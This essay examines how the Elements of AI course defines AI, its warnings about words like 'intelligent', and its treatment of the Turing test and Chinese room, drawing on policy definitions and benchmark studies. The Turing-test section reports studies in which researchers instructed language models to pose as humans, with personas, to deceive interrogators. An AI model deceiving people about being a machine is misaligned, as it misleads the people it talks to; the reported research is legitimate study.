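# How Elements of AI defines AI, and Teemu Roos's message that AI is not magic

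## What is Elements of AI, and how does it define AI?

Elements of AI is a free online course on the basics of artificial intelligence (AI) for people with no background in programming or mathematics. The University of Helsinki launched it in spring 2018 with Reaktor, a Finnish technology company. MinnaLearn, a learning company, has since replaced Reaktor as partner. The course's credits page lists Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the university, as lead instructor and project lead. It credits the original concept to Ville Valtonen, then head of online education at Reaktor and later the founder of MinnaLearn.

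The course's founders wanted to teach the basics of AI to one percent of Finland's population, according to *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*, a May 2023 announcement by the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). Finland gave the course to all Europeans in 2019, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, and the European Commission translated the course into the Union's official languages, according to *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, from the Finnish ministry STM. The course's website, Elements of AI, listed more than 2 million sign-ups by April 2026.

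The stated goal on the same site is "to demystify AI." Soon after the launch, Roos said in a University of Helsinki press release, "We want to demystify technology and dispel unnecessary fears through education."

The course has two parts, Introduction to AI and Building AI. Building AI teaches algorithms and works best for people who know some Python. Introduction to AI takes about 30 hours and has six chapters, which the overview page of Elements of AI lists as What is AI?, AI problem solving, Real world AI, Machine learning, Neural networks, and Implications. The first section of the first chapter defines AI.

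The wording of that section depends on the date. The software developer 솔웅, who blogs in Korean, posted its English text with a translation in *Elements of AI* (2018) on 27 May 2018. A student's notes from March 2023, *Elements of AI Part 1 Chapter 1. What is AI?* (2023), record the same reasons for confusion and the same advice on usage, so the section seems to have changed little in five years. Late in 2023, the course team made its largest revision up to then in response to ChatGPT and other language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text), which the Czech partner organisation prg.ai announced in *Popular AI basics course expanded with current topics and resources*. The 2018 definition therefore predates the chatbots that many people now associate with AI.

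### Why the public idea of AI is vague

The 2018 text opens with the complaint that people had begun to use "AI" for things that used to have other names, including statistics, business analytics and hand-coded if-then rules. The course team offers three reasons for the confusion.

One is that researchers have no agreed definition of AI. An old joke in the field defines it as "cool things that computers can't do". Under that definition, AI can never make progress, because a problem stops being AI as soon as a computer can solve it. The team sees some truth in the joke. Automatic search and planning had been part of AI fifty years earlier, but by 2018 every computer science student learned them as ordinary techniques. The team expected some methods for handling uncertain information to move to statistics soon. A University of Illinois course text from spring 2026 also describes "problems and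 algorithms entering and exiting" AI more often than they do in many other fields.

The team thinks science fiction makes the confusion worse. Its robots tend to be either friendly servants who wonder, like Pinocchio, whether they can become human, or creatures that turn on their masters, like the Golem of Prague. Both kinds are essentially human characters in metal bodies, because readers would find a truly alien intelligence hard to relate to. The team suggests reading such stories as metaphors for the human condition. Its view of science fiction's effect is plausible, but the section gives no evidence of how much films and novels shape what people believe about AI.

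The remaining reason is that what is easy for people can be very hard for machines, and the reverse. To pick up an object, a person has to scan the surroundings, find something graspable, plan a path for the hand, contract a series of muscles and squeeze with the right force. This feels effortless only because of millions of years of evolution and several years of childhood practice. Chess feels hard and takes people years to master, but it suits computers well because they can follow simple rules through billions of computations a second. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Getting a robot to grab a chess piece and move it without knocking over the board turned out to be harder. Newcomers who judge a machine by how clever a person would have to be to do the same thing will often overestimate or underestimate it.

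### Autonomy and adaptivity

The Elements of AI team characterizes AI by two properties, autonomy and adaptivity. The 2018 text defines autonomy as the "ability to perform tasks in complex environments without constant guidance by a user" and adaptivity as the "ability to improve performance by learning from experience".

A property can be characteristic of a group even if some members lack it. Flying is characteristic of birds, for example, but penguins are birds that can't fly. The section doesn't require a system to show both properties, and it doesn't specify how much of either is needed, how complex an environment has to be, or when the learning must take place.

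The definition's looseness is partly deliberate. The team says that some methods are clearly AI or clearly not, but that others involve "a pinch of AI", as a dish may have a pinch of salt. They suggest that asking about a system's "AIness" can make more sense than arguing over whether it is AI.

The section also discourages the phrase "an AI". Because AI is a scientific discipline, a collection of concepts, problems and methods, "an AI" is as odd as "a biology". The section recommends "an AI method" to anyone who wants to talk like a professional. The team admits that the phrase "an AI" is common and often harmless, but considers one headline, in which Google's artificial intelligence "built an AI" better than any made by humans, among the most misleading it has seen. With "AI method" in both places, the headline would describe software that searches for good designs of other software, which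 is still interesting but much less eerie.

The advice is weaker as a rule of language, and it doesn't fit the definition well, because only a system can drive a car or learn from experience, not a discipline. A later exercise in the same chapter rephrases the definition as "autonomous and adaptive systems". The word "AI" has at least two established uses, for the field and for the things the field makes, and the comparison with biology covers only the field. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel deliberately uses the countable noun in *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), where something is "an AI" if it is both artificial and intelligent, with vague boundaries on both words.

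### "Is this AI or not?"

The section ends with an exercise in which students sort seven technologies into "yes", "no" and "kind of". A student's copy of the course's answers, *Answers For Elements For AI* (2021), gives more than one answer for several of them. The table compares those answers with the ones we get by applying the two properties directly.

| Technology | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Answers in the 2021 copy |
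|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with sums and preset functions | Recalculates unaided, but in a trivial environment | None | No |
| Curve fitted to past stock prices | Little; a person picks the type of curve and uses the forecast | Some; the curve shifts with new data | Yes, no, kind of |
| GPS navigation | High; finds the route by itself | None in basic route search | Yes, no, kind of |
| Music recommendation | High; picks songs without instructions | High; learns from listening behaviour | Yes |
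| Large-scale data storage and streaming | Serves many users unaided | None | No |
| Photo brightness and contrast | None; the user moves a slider | None | No, kind of |
| Style transfer (a photo redone as, say, an impressionist painting) | Some; the user picks a style and the software does the rest | Only while developers build it | Yes |

Music recommendation is the easy case. Chant points out in *AI or not?*, a quiz for schools with nearly the same items, that the system learns from the behaviour of all its users, not only yours.

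The stock-price curve shows how little "learning from experience" can involve. In the simplest version, someone assumes that the price follows a straight line, price = a + b × time, and a program finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors on past prices. New prices change a and b, so the forecast depends on experience. But the program adjusts only two numbers, and whether more data improves the forecast depends on whether a straight line was a sensible choice. The course teaches regression, the family of methods that includes this one, in its chapter on machine learning. All three answers are defensible.

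In 2018 the item on photo filters read "Image filters in applications such as Photoshop", which could cover a great deal. By 2021 it was about brightness and contrast, where "no" is much easier to defend because the software applies a fixed formula to each pixel. Chant allows that even these filters may involve a little AI, since developers may use it to tune them automatically.

Two other items fit the definition less well. A basic GPS navigator searches a map for the fastest path and learns nothing. The part of a large streaming service that stores and delivers files also learns nothing, and it runs day and night for many users without anyone guiding it. The two look much alike in autonomy and adaptivity, yet the accepted answers for GPS include "yes", while the only accepted answer for storage is "no". Chant explains that storage is neither adaptive nor autonomous, which is true only if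 autonomy means more than running unattended. The difference seems to be that the navigator computes a route, while the storage system returns files that somebody put in. That is a sensible distinction, but it doesn't follow from either of the course's two properties.

The team knows that the definition has problems. Another exercise in the 2021 copy has students compare three definitions: the joke, "machines imitating intelligent human behavior", and "autonomous and adaptive systems". According to the model answer, the last captures robots and self-driving cars, but "autonomous" is unclear (is a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous, or a spam filter?), and AI systems need not be autonomous at all, since people and machines often achieve more together. The course therefore drops autonomy as a strict requirement in this answer, and drops adaptivity as one in its treatment of GPS.

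### A chess program that never learns

A classic chess program uses a method called minimax. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, down to some fixed depth. It scores the positions at the bottom with a formula that programmers wrote, for example by counting pieces. Then it works back up, taking the highest score at each of its own turns and the lowest at each of the opponent's. Suppose the opponent's replies to move A lead to scores of +3 and −2, and the replies to move B lead to 0 and +1. A good opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so move A is worth −2, move B is worth 0, and the program plays B.

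Such a program needs no guidance during a game, even though chess has more positions than anyone could list. But it has no adaptivity. If it has no random element and its opponent repeats the same moves, it will lose its thousandth game exactly as it lost its first. If the definition required both autonomy and adaptivity, this program would not be AI.

Elements of AI treats game-tree search as AI. The opening section uses Deep Blue as an example, and the second chapter, on AI problem solving, teaches search in games and includes a game-tree exercise. This fits the course's definition only if AI is a matter of degree, so that a program with a good deal of autonomy and no adaptivity can still have enough "AIness" overall to count.

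Another Finnish course, Aalto University's *AI and Generative Models*, discusses a tic-tac-toe program that follows fixed instructions and happens to make good moves, and whether anyone who calls it AI must also count a thermostat. Schwitzgebel observes that a narrow notion of intelligence would exclude the rigid if-then programs of the 1960s to 1980s, which are arguably central examples of what people have called AI. The computer scientist Pei Wang instead defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which rules out a program that never adapts, however well it plays. Wang's definition is sharper than the one in Elements of AI, but it excludes much of the field's early work. The looser definition seems better for a beginners' course meant to explain how people actually use the word.

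### A language model with fixed parameters

A language model raises the question of when the learning has to happen. The model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. During training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that follows, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Developers then typically freeze the parameters and release the model. After that, the parameters stay the same however many conversations the model has, unless the developers train it again.

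If adaptivity means learning while in use, the frozen model has hardly any. Its output does depend on what the user typed earlier in the conversation, because that text goes in again as input, and a few worked examples often improve the answers. That improvement ends when the conversation does, unless the product saves notes and feeds them back in.

If learning before release counts, the model is extremely adaptive, since nearly everything it can do comes from training. The course team evidently reads its definition this way. The 2021 model answer praises the definition for fitting machine learning methods that "adapt to the training data", and style transfer gets a "yes" although its learning may be over before the user opens the app. On this reading the language model is clearly AI, and the definition covers a technology that its writers did not have in mind in 2018. Students would still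 benefit from hearing about both readings, because someone who is told that AI systems "learn from experience" may easily conclude that a chatbot remembers the correction they gave it last week.

Autonomy is harder to attribute to a language model itself, because it depends on the software around the model. In a chat window, the model produces a few paragraphs without guidance and then does nothing until the next message. If software connects the same model to a web browser and feeds each result back in as the next input, the system may continue for hours.

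### The same two words in policy and law

Both properties also appear in the two most influential official definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that adopted AI principles in 2019, revised its definition in 2023. The version on its website defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from its input, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The second sentence of the definition reads, "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment."

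The OECD added adaptiveness to its definition of AI in 2023. In explaining the update, it says that some systems continue to evolve after release, such as recommenders that adapt to a person's tastes or speech recognition that adapts to a voice. Adaptiveness is not a requirement, since the OECD calls it an "additional characterisation" of an important group of systems.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has a definition close to that of Elements of AI. *Article 3*, point 1, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this point. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026).

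The OECD and EU definitions are intentionally similar. Recital 12 of the Artificial Intelligence Act calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations, and the OECD hoped its update would bring the two definitions closer together. Neither the recital nor the OECD's explanation mentions the Finnish course, and the overlap in vocabulary is not evidence of influence.

The course and the EU AI Act also mean different things by adaptiveness. Recital 12 of the Act explains it as self-learning that lets a system change "while in use", whereas the course also counts learning that ended before release. A language model that stops learning before release is therefore adaptive in the course's sense but barely, if at all, in the Act's.

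The Act does not require adaptiveness, so the model can still count as AI in law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) conclude from the word "may" in the Act's definition that self-learning after release is "facultative and thus not a decisive condition". Autonomy is necessary, but the bar is low. A system that needs a person to type in the input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. The guidelines name language models that learn to predict the next token as an example of AI. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

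The Act distinguishes AI from other software mainly by the capacity to infer, which the Commission calls "indispensable" and which has no counterpart in the course's definition. A system can infer through machine learning or through logic and encoded knowledge. This criterion comes close to the distinction the exercise needed between the navigator and the storage service. Like the course, the Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets and database software from its definition, reasoning that they only follow fixed instructions.

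Inference is also a difficult criterion in borderline cases, because the Commission excludes some systems that infer only in a narrow way, such as a forecast that always predicts the historical average of a stock price and a chess program that uses minimax. The chess example is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the guidelines, which lists search methods among the techniques that make something AI. Part of the Commission's reasoning is that such programs "may lack adaptability" compared with systems that learn from experience, though it has just declared adaptability optional. For systems that support mathematical optimisation, the Commission even treats many years of established use as a possible sign that a method is only "basic data processing", which is close to the old joke that AI means cool things that computers can't do.

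A teacher can accept "kind of" as an answer, but a company needs to know whether the Act covers its product. The Commission nonetheless offers no mechanical test or complete list, and asks for each system to be judged on its own characteristics. The practical effect of that judgement is limited because, according to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

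## Which words does the course warn against, and is it right?

Right after defining autonomy and adaptivity, Elements of AI warns that many of the words people use about AI can mislead. The 2018 text that 솔웅 posted gives "learning", "understanding" and "intelligence" as common examples. The course calls these "suitcase words", a term it takes from Marvin Minsky, a cognitive scientist and AI pioneer. A suitcase word carries many meanings, and the listener may take in all of them even if the speaker meant only one.

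### Minsky's suitcases

Minsky was mostly concerned with how people describe their own minds. In the interview *Consciousness is a Big Suitcase* (1998), he described most words for the mind, including "consciousness", "learning" and "memory", as "suitcase-like jumbles of different ideas". He guessed that consciousness covers 40 or 50 mechanisms, and that people say "memory" to avoid describing what may be dozens of separate phenomena. People assume that a single word names a single thing, so they don't try to break it into parts.

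Minsky examines one of these suitcase words, "consciousness", in *Part IV. Consciousness* (2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*. A woman called Joan is crossing a street when she hears a car. She hesitates, decides to run, and later reflects that her injured knee could have got her killed. Minsky lists 27 things she did, such as recognizing a sound, imagining possible futures and judging her choice afterwards, rather than asking how conscious she was. He says that each needs its own explanation, and that the same is true of the things we call "intelligence".

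Minsky wasn't asking people to give these words up. An imaginary psychologist in the chapter points out that they work well in everyday life because everyone shares the same jumbled ideas. Minsky adds that strict definitions can make things worse while the ideas behind them may still be wrong.

The course team turns this observation about people into a warning about machines, which is a somewhat different use. Minsky wanted to build machines that think. His argument implies that "does the system understand?" is many questions at once, and that the answer to some of them may be yes. It doesn't imply that a machine lacks whatever a suitcase word covers. The March 2023 text in *Elements of AI Part 1 Chapter 1. What is AI?* is compatible with this, because the team writes that the AI system in a self-driving car doesn't see, understand or know how to drive safely "in the way a human being" does,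 which leaves open what it does instead.

The team gives no example for "learning", and uses the word to define adaptivity. It could hardly avoid the word in a course with a chapter on machine learning. But "learning" may need the warning most, because under that definition, fitting a line to stock prices and picking up a language as a child are both learning from experience.

### The melanoma detector and the T-shirt

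The team's example for "intelligent" is a system that detects signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Developers typically tune such software on many photographs with known diagnoses, and it then returns a score for each new image. If it does this well, someone may call it intelligent. The listener then thinks of an intelligent person, who could also go to the grocery store, cook dinner, and wash and fold laundry, although the detector can only return a score.

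For "understand", the example is a computer vision system that divides an image into cars, pedestrians, buildings and road. Someone says that the system understands images. A driver who understood the scene would know what to do about a pedestrian whose T-shirt has a photo of a road printed on it, but the vision system may have learned only which patterns of pixels go with which labels. It might label the print "road" or the whole figure "pedestrian". We can't tell from good labels on ordinary street scenes which it would do, or whether any part of the car's software represents that there is a person inside the shirt.

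Both listeners mistakenly infer from one performance the wider competence that a person with that skill would have. This inference usually works for people. A dermatologist who can spot melanoma can almost certainly fold laundry, because she has a body and went through childhood and years of school before learning dermatology. The inference is unreliable for a machine that learned to spot melanoma from labelled photographs, because it has none of that background.

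Test scores give the inference some support in people. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different cognitive tests tend to rise and fall together, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain why (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). One such factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, which still leaves plenty of room for error. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect could make both people and language models more or less accurate. People who got a question wrong were also much more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again, so inattention can't fully explain their errors.

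### Is intelligence like temperature?

The team also says that intelligence is not a single dimension like temperature. We can tell whether Helsinki is warmer than Rome, but the team thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a chess-playing algorithm is more intelligent than a spam filter, because AI is narrow and the ability to solve one problem "tells us nothing" about the ability to solve another. Minsky's draft chapter quotes a similar comparison by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who thought that the noun "consciousness" misleads people into looking for one thing, like temperature or pressure.

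The team is still right about the chess program and the spam filter. Neither can attempt the other's task, so there is no common test to compare them on. But the claim was about AI systems in general, and language models can attempt almost any task that can be put into text. Researchers can give many models the same tests and check whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

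To a large extent, they do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch uses the overlaps to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. Roughly, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model two units above it should score about 88 percent. Software searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, a single C per model would predict the scores badly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark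 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match between predicted and actual scores.

In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. For language models, the team's "nothing" is therefore wrong, because we can infer quite a lot about success on one problem from success on another.

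The nature of the common factor is less clear. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical regularity in test scores from a single capacity that causes it. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives everything, and a "contingent" world, in which developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The contingent world is closer to the theory that Minsky and Seymour Papert developed in *The Society of Mind*. According to the Academy of Achievement's summary, that theory holds that different tasks require fundamentally different mechanisms.

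There is some weak evidence for the contingent view. Epoch looked for patterns beyond general capability and found a small one, of borderline significance, in which some models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized these as Anthropic's Claude models. In Krakauer's data, one factor explains 90 percent of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models, but part of that reflects newer models being better at everything. With the time trend removed, the figure is 77 percent. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before answering. The 64 percent figure comes from only four models, so we don't consider it strong evidence.

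A single score also hides differences that matter to users. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. And a high score doesn't guarantee good work outside benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

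### Hard problems solved, easy ones missed

Inferring one skill from another is least reliable when people judge a model by what a person would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers ran each question repeatedly on 18 models.

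The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Some drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. But a person who can count the mugs in one picture can normally count them in the next, and a user who sees one correct answer will expect the same of the model.

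Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the T-shirt example still illustrates a real weakness. However, Kelly and colleagues chose exam questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and where a failure would look absurd. The results show that such failures persist, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra got the best score, 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Since that model is also near the top of the ECI, general capability and reliability on easy questions may be related after all.

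The contrast with people is larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of visual tasks such as counting regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while the best of six models scored 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.5 percent. Newer models have since replaced these. Yet models like these outperform most people at competition mathematics and programming, so no single number can show how they compare with people. The team is right that a single scale, like the one for temperature, doesn't work for ranking language models against people, though it works fairly well for ranking the models against each other.

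### Does human-sounding wording mislead people?

The warning also assumes that words influence what people believe about a system. Nanna Inie and colleagues tested a related idea in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products and asked which product they would trust. They randomly assigned people to read descriptions that either presented the products as thinking, acting or communicating like a person, or avoided such language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and type of human-like wording than on whether the wording was human-like at all.

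This counts against the simple idea that calling a machine intelligent makes people trust it. It doesn't refute the course team's claim, which is about what else people think the machine can do. Someone could distrust a melanoma detector and still greatly overestimate what else it can do. A more direct test would describe the same detector either as "intelligent" or as software that flags suspicious photographs, then ask people which other tasks it could perform.

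Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming studied beliefs rather than wording in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). In their experiment, 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and then decided whether to change their answers on its advice. Those who considered it more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions tended to take less. These are correlations, so they don't show that the belief caused the behaviour. But they suggest that "intelligent" deserves more of a teacher's attention than "feels", at least if the worry is that people will rely on a system too much.

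### The case for talking this way

Describing a machine in words made for people can also be the most practical way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. You treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, work out what it ought to do given those beliefs and goals, and expect it to do that. His standard example was a chess computer. Nobody can trace the millions of positions a minimax program examines, but an opponent who assumes it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat to its queen will often predict its next move.

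For Dennett, talking this way is justified when it predicts behavior successfully, a condition that usefully limits where it applies. "It wants to protect its queen" helps predict a chess program's moves, but nothing outside chess. The limits are harder to find with a language model, since an assumption of competence that works for a programming task may fail on a picture of coffee mugs. The team's examples are better read as a warning against extending the stance without checking than as a reason to give it up.

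The computer scientist Murray Shanahan takes roughly this position in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He accepts that people naturally say a model "knows" or "believes" things, as they might say a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed. He advises keeping in mind how the model works, particularly when these words start to influence conclusions about what it can do. For example, a model that names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon has produced words likely to follow the question, given the text it learned from. In later work with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can use ordinary psychological words for the character without assuming that the underlying model has the same beliefs or desires.

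The course team is similarly relaxed in practice. It calls "Data from wearables helped teach an AI to spot signs of diabetes" a pretty good headline, apart from the countable "an AI", because the headline stresses the data and makes clear that the system detects signs and doesn't diagnose or choose treatments. "Teach" and "spot" are words usually used for people, but few readers will think the system has broader medical abilities.

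## What does the course say about the Turing test, the Chinese room and general AI, and does it still hold?

The first chapter of Elements of AI ends with a section called Philosophy of AI, on whether a machine that behaves intelligently really is intelligent. Its text changed very little for years. The wording in *Philosophy of AI*, a blogger's copy from August 2020, is almost the same as in the March 2023 notes, *Elements of AI Part 1 Chapter 1. What is AI?*. The Greek version, *Η φιλοσοφία της ΤΝ*, still matched both when someone printed it in June 2024.

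### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks, in the passage that York University reprints, whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

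Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People have often treated this forecast as a pass mark for the test.

The course team describes the simpler, well-known version of the Turing test, in which an interrogator chats with a computer and a person and has to say which is which. If the interrogator can't tell, the computer passes and, according to the argument, must have reached human-level intelligence. The team mainly objects that the test may measure humanlike behavior more than intelligence.

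The course's example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it guessed three and changed the subject. It later gave the same answer for an ant. Odd answers are easier to excuse in a boy writing in a foreign language, and Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges at a 2014 contest. The organisers announced a pass because that is just over the 30 percent error rate in Turing's forecast. Goostman failed the test as the course team describes it, because two thirds of the judges weren't fooled, and the team sensibly puts "passed" in quotation marks.

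### Language models take the test

Language models have since done much better in a stricter test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, first released in 2025) analysed 1,023 games played by psychology undergraduates and people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. Someone guessing at random would choose the machine half the time, so a machine passes if interrogators choose it as the human at least about that often.

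The researchers instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also told some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new participants. The table combines their five-minute results with the 15-minute results reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

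| System | Persona | Picked as human, 5 minutes | Picked as human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

These results support the course team's objection better than Goostman does. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it did no better. In an earlier, easier test, where interrogators talked to one witness at a time, GPT-4o with a persona passed for human 77 percent of the time. The persona changed how the model wrote but did not improve its ability to reason.

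Interrogators also paid attention mostly to manner, making small talk in 61 percent of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Verdicts based on a witness not knowing something were among the most accurate, so a modern model has to give less knowledgeable answers than it could. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness."

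The 73 percent figure is also odd evidence that GPT-4.5 is indistinguishable from a person. Interrogators who noticed no difference would have picked it as the human about half the time. They evidently noticed a difference and thought it made GPT-4.5 more likely to be the human.

The same thing happened in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. They had the model write its own role prompt, which partly answers the complaint that researchers had written the model's role for it. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. Judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in two of them.

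This study is small, which makes it easier for the model to pass, because it passes unless judges do significantly better than chance. With 36 verdicts, the result is consistent with judges being right anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds of the time. The study also didn't include a weak chatbot like ELIZA to test whether these judges could catch a poor imitator.

Machines do worse in some other formats. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI from humans with 72 percent accuracy, though the AI messages were on average more than three times as long as the human ones, which may have given them away. In the speech tests of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English system human 38 percent of the time, against 87 percent for real speakers. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes ten games in which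 interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Some models can therefore be said to pass the Turing test in one-to-one written chats with suitable prompts, which is still a much stronger result than Goostman's.

Passing the Turing test may also take more ability than the course team's objection suggests. Segersven and Henttonen argue that calling it surface mimicry "understates how much competence fluent interaction requires". Goostman relied on evading questions, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 had to give believable answers to whatever its Finnish judges asked. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people who accept that language models have passed infer that the models think, while others deny that they are intelligent at all.

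### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument for the denial in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In the course team's version, a person who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with a big manual. Someone outside slips in notes in Chinese. The person inside looks up a reply in the manual, copies it out and passes it back, and the person outside gets the impression of talking to a Chinese speaker.

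Searle argues, roughly, that a program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape. The person in the room follows such rules and produces the right replies without understanding Chinese, so following the rules can't be enough for understanding. A computer running the same program does only what the person did, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, at least not just by running the program.

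Elements of AI applies Searle's argument to a self-driving car. The car's AI system doesn't see or understand as a person does, so on Searle's view its intelligent behaviour is fundamentally different from being intelligent.

Elements of AI also presents the Chinese room as an argument against the idea that intelligence breaks down into small mechanical instructions. That is a little misleading, because in the thought experiment mechanical instructions do produce perfect Chinese conversation. Searle accepts the behaviour but denies that it amounts to understanding, so better driving by the car would not be evidence against him.

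The systems reply may be the most important of the many replies to Searle. Its defenders concede that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the manual, the notes and the scratch paper. The whole system could understand Chinese, just as a person can understand English although no single neuron does.

Searle answered that the person could memorise the manual, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can respond that the memorised program might support a second mind that understands Chinese in the same head, inaccessible to the person, though Searle found this idea absurd.

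It does sound strange, but that isn't enough to support his argument. The person's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing in the setup understands it, even in the memorised version. The systems reply is also incomplete, because the possibility that a whole system understands Chinese is no evidence that it does.

Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable at the scale of a language model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would take more than 6,000 years per token. We can't be very confident about what such a process would or wouldn't understand just from imagining someone with a manual.

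Another response, the robot reply, is that symbols in a self-driving car could have a meaning that they lack in a sealed room, because the car has cameras and can act on what they detect. Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. The person now receives symbols that happen to come from a camera and sends out symbols that happen to move the wheels, but still doesn't know what any of them mean. The systems reply can be made here as well.

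Neither the Greek text nor the 2020 English copy of Elements of AI mentions any of these replies. The Greek text only links to an encyclopedia article on the argument. A beginners' course can't cover decades of debate, but one sentence on the systems reply would have let students know that many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion.

The team then sets the question aside because it finds the definitions of intelligence and consciousness extremely elusive and the debate about them apparently endless. It cites John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", who thought the philosophy of AI would probably influence AI researchers no more than the philosophy of science influences working scientists. The team therefore focuses on systems that solve practical problems and doesn't worry much about whether those systems are intelligent or only behave as if they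 were.

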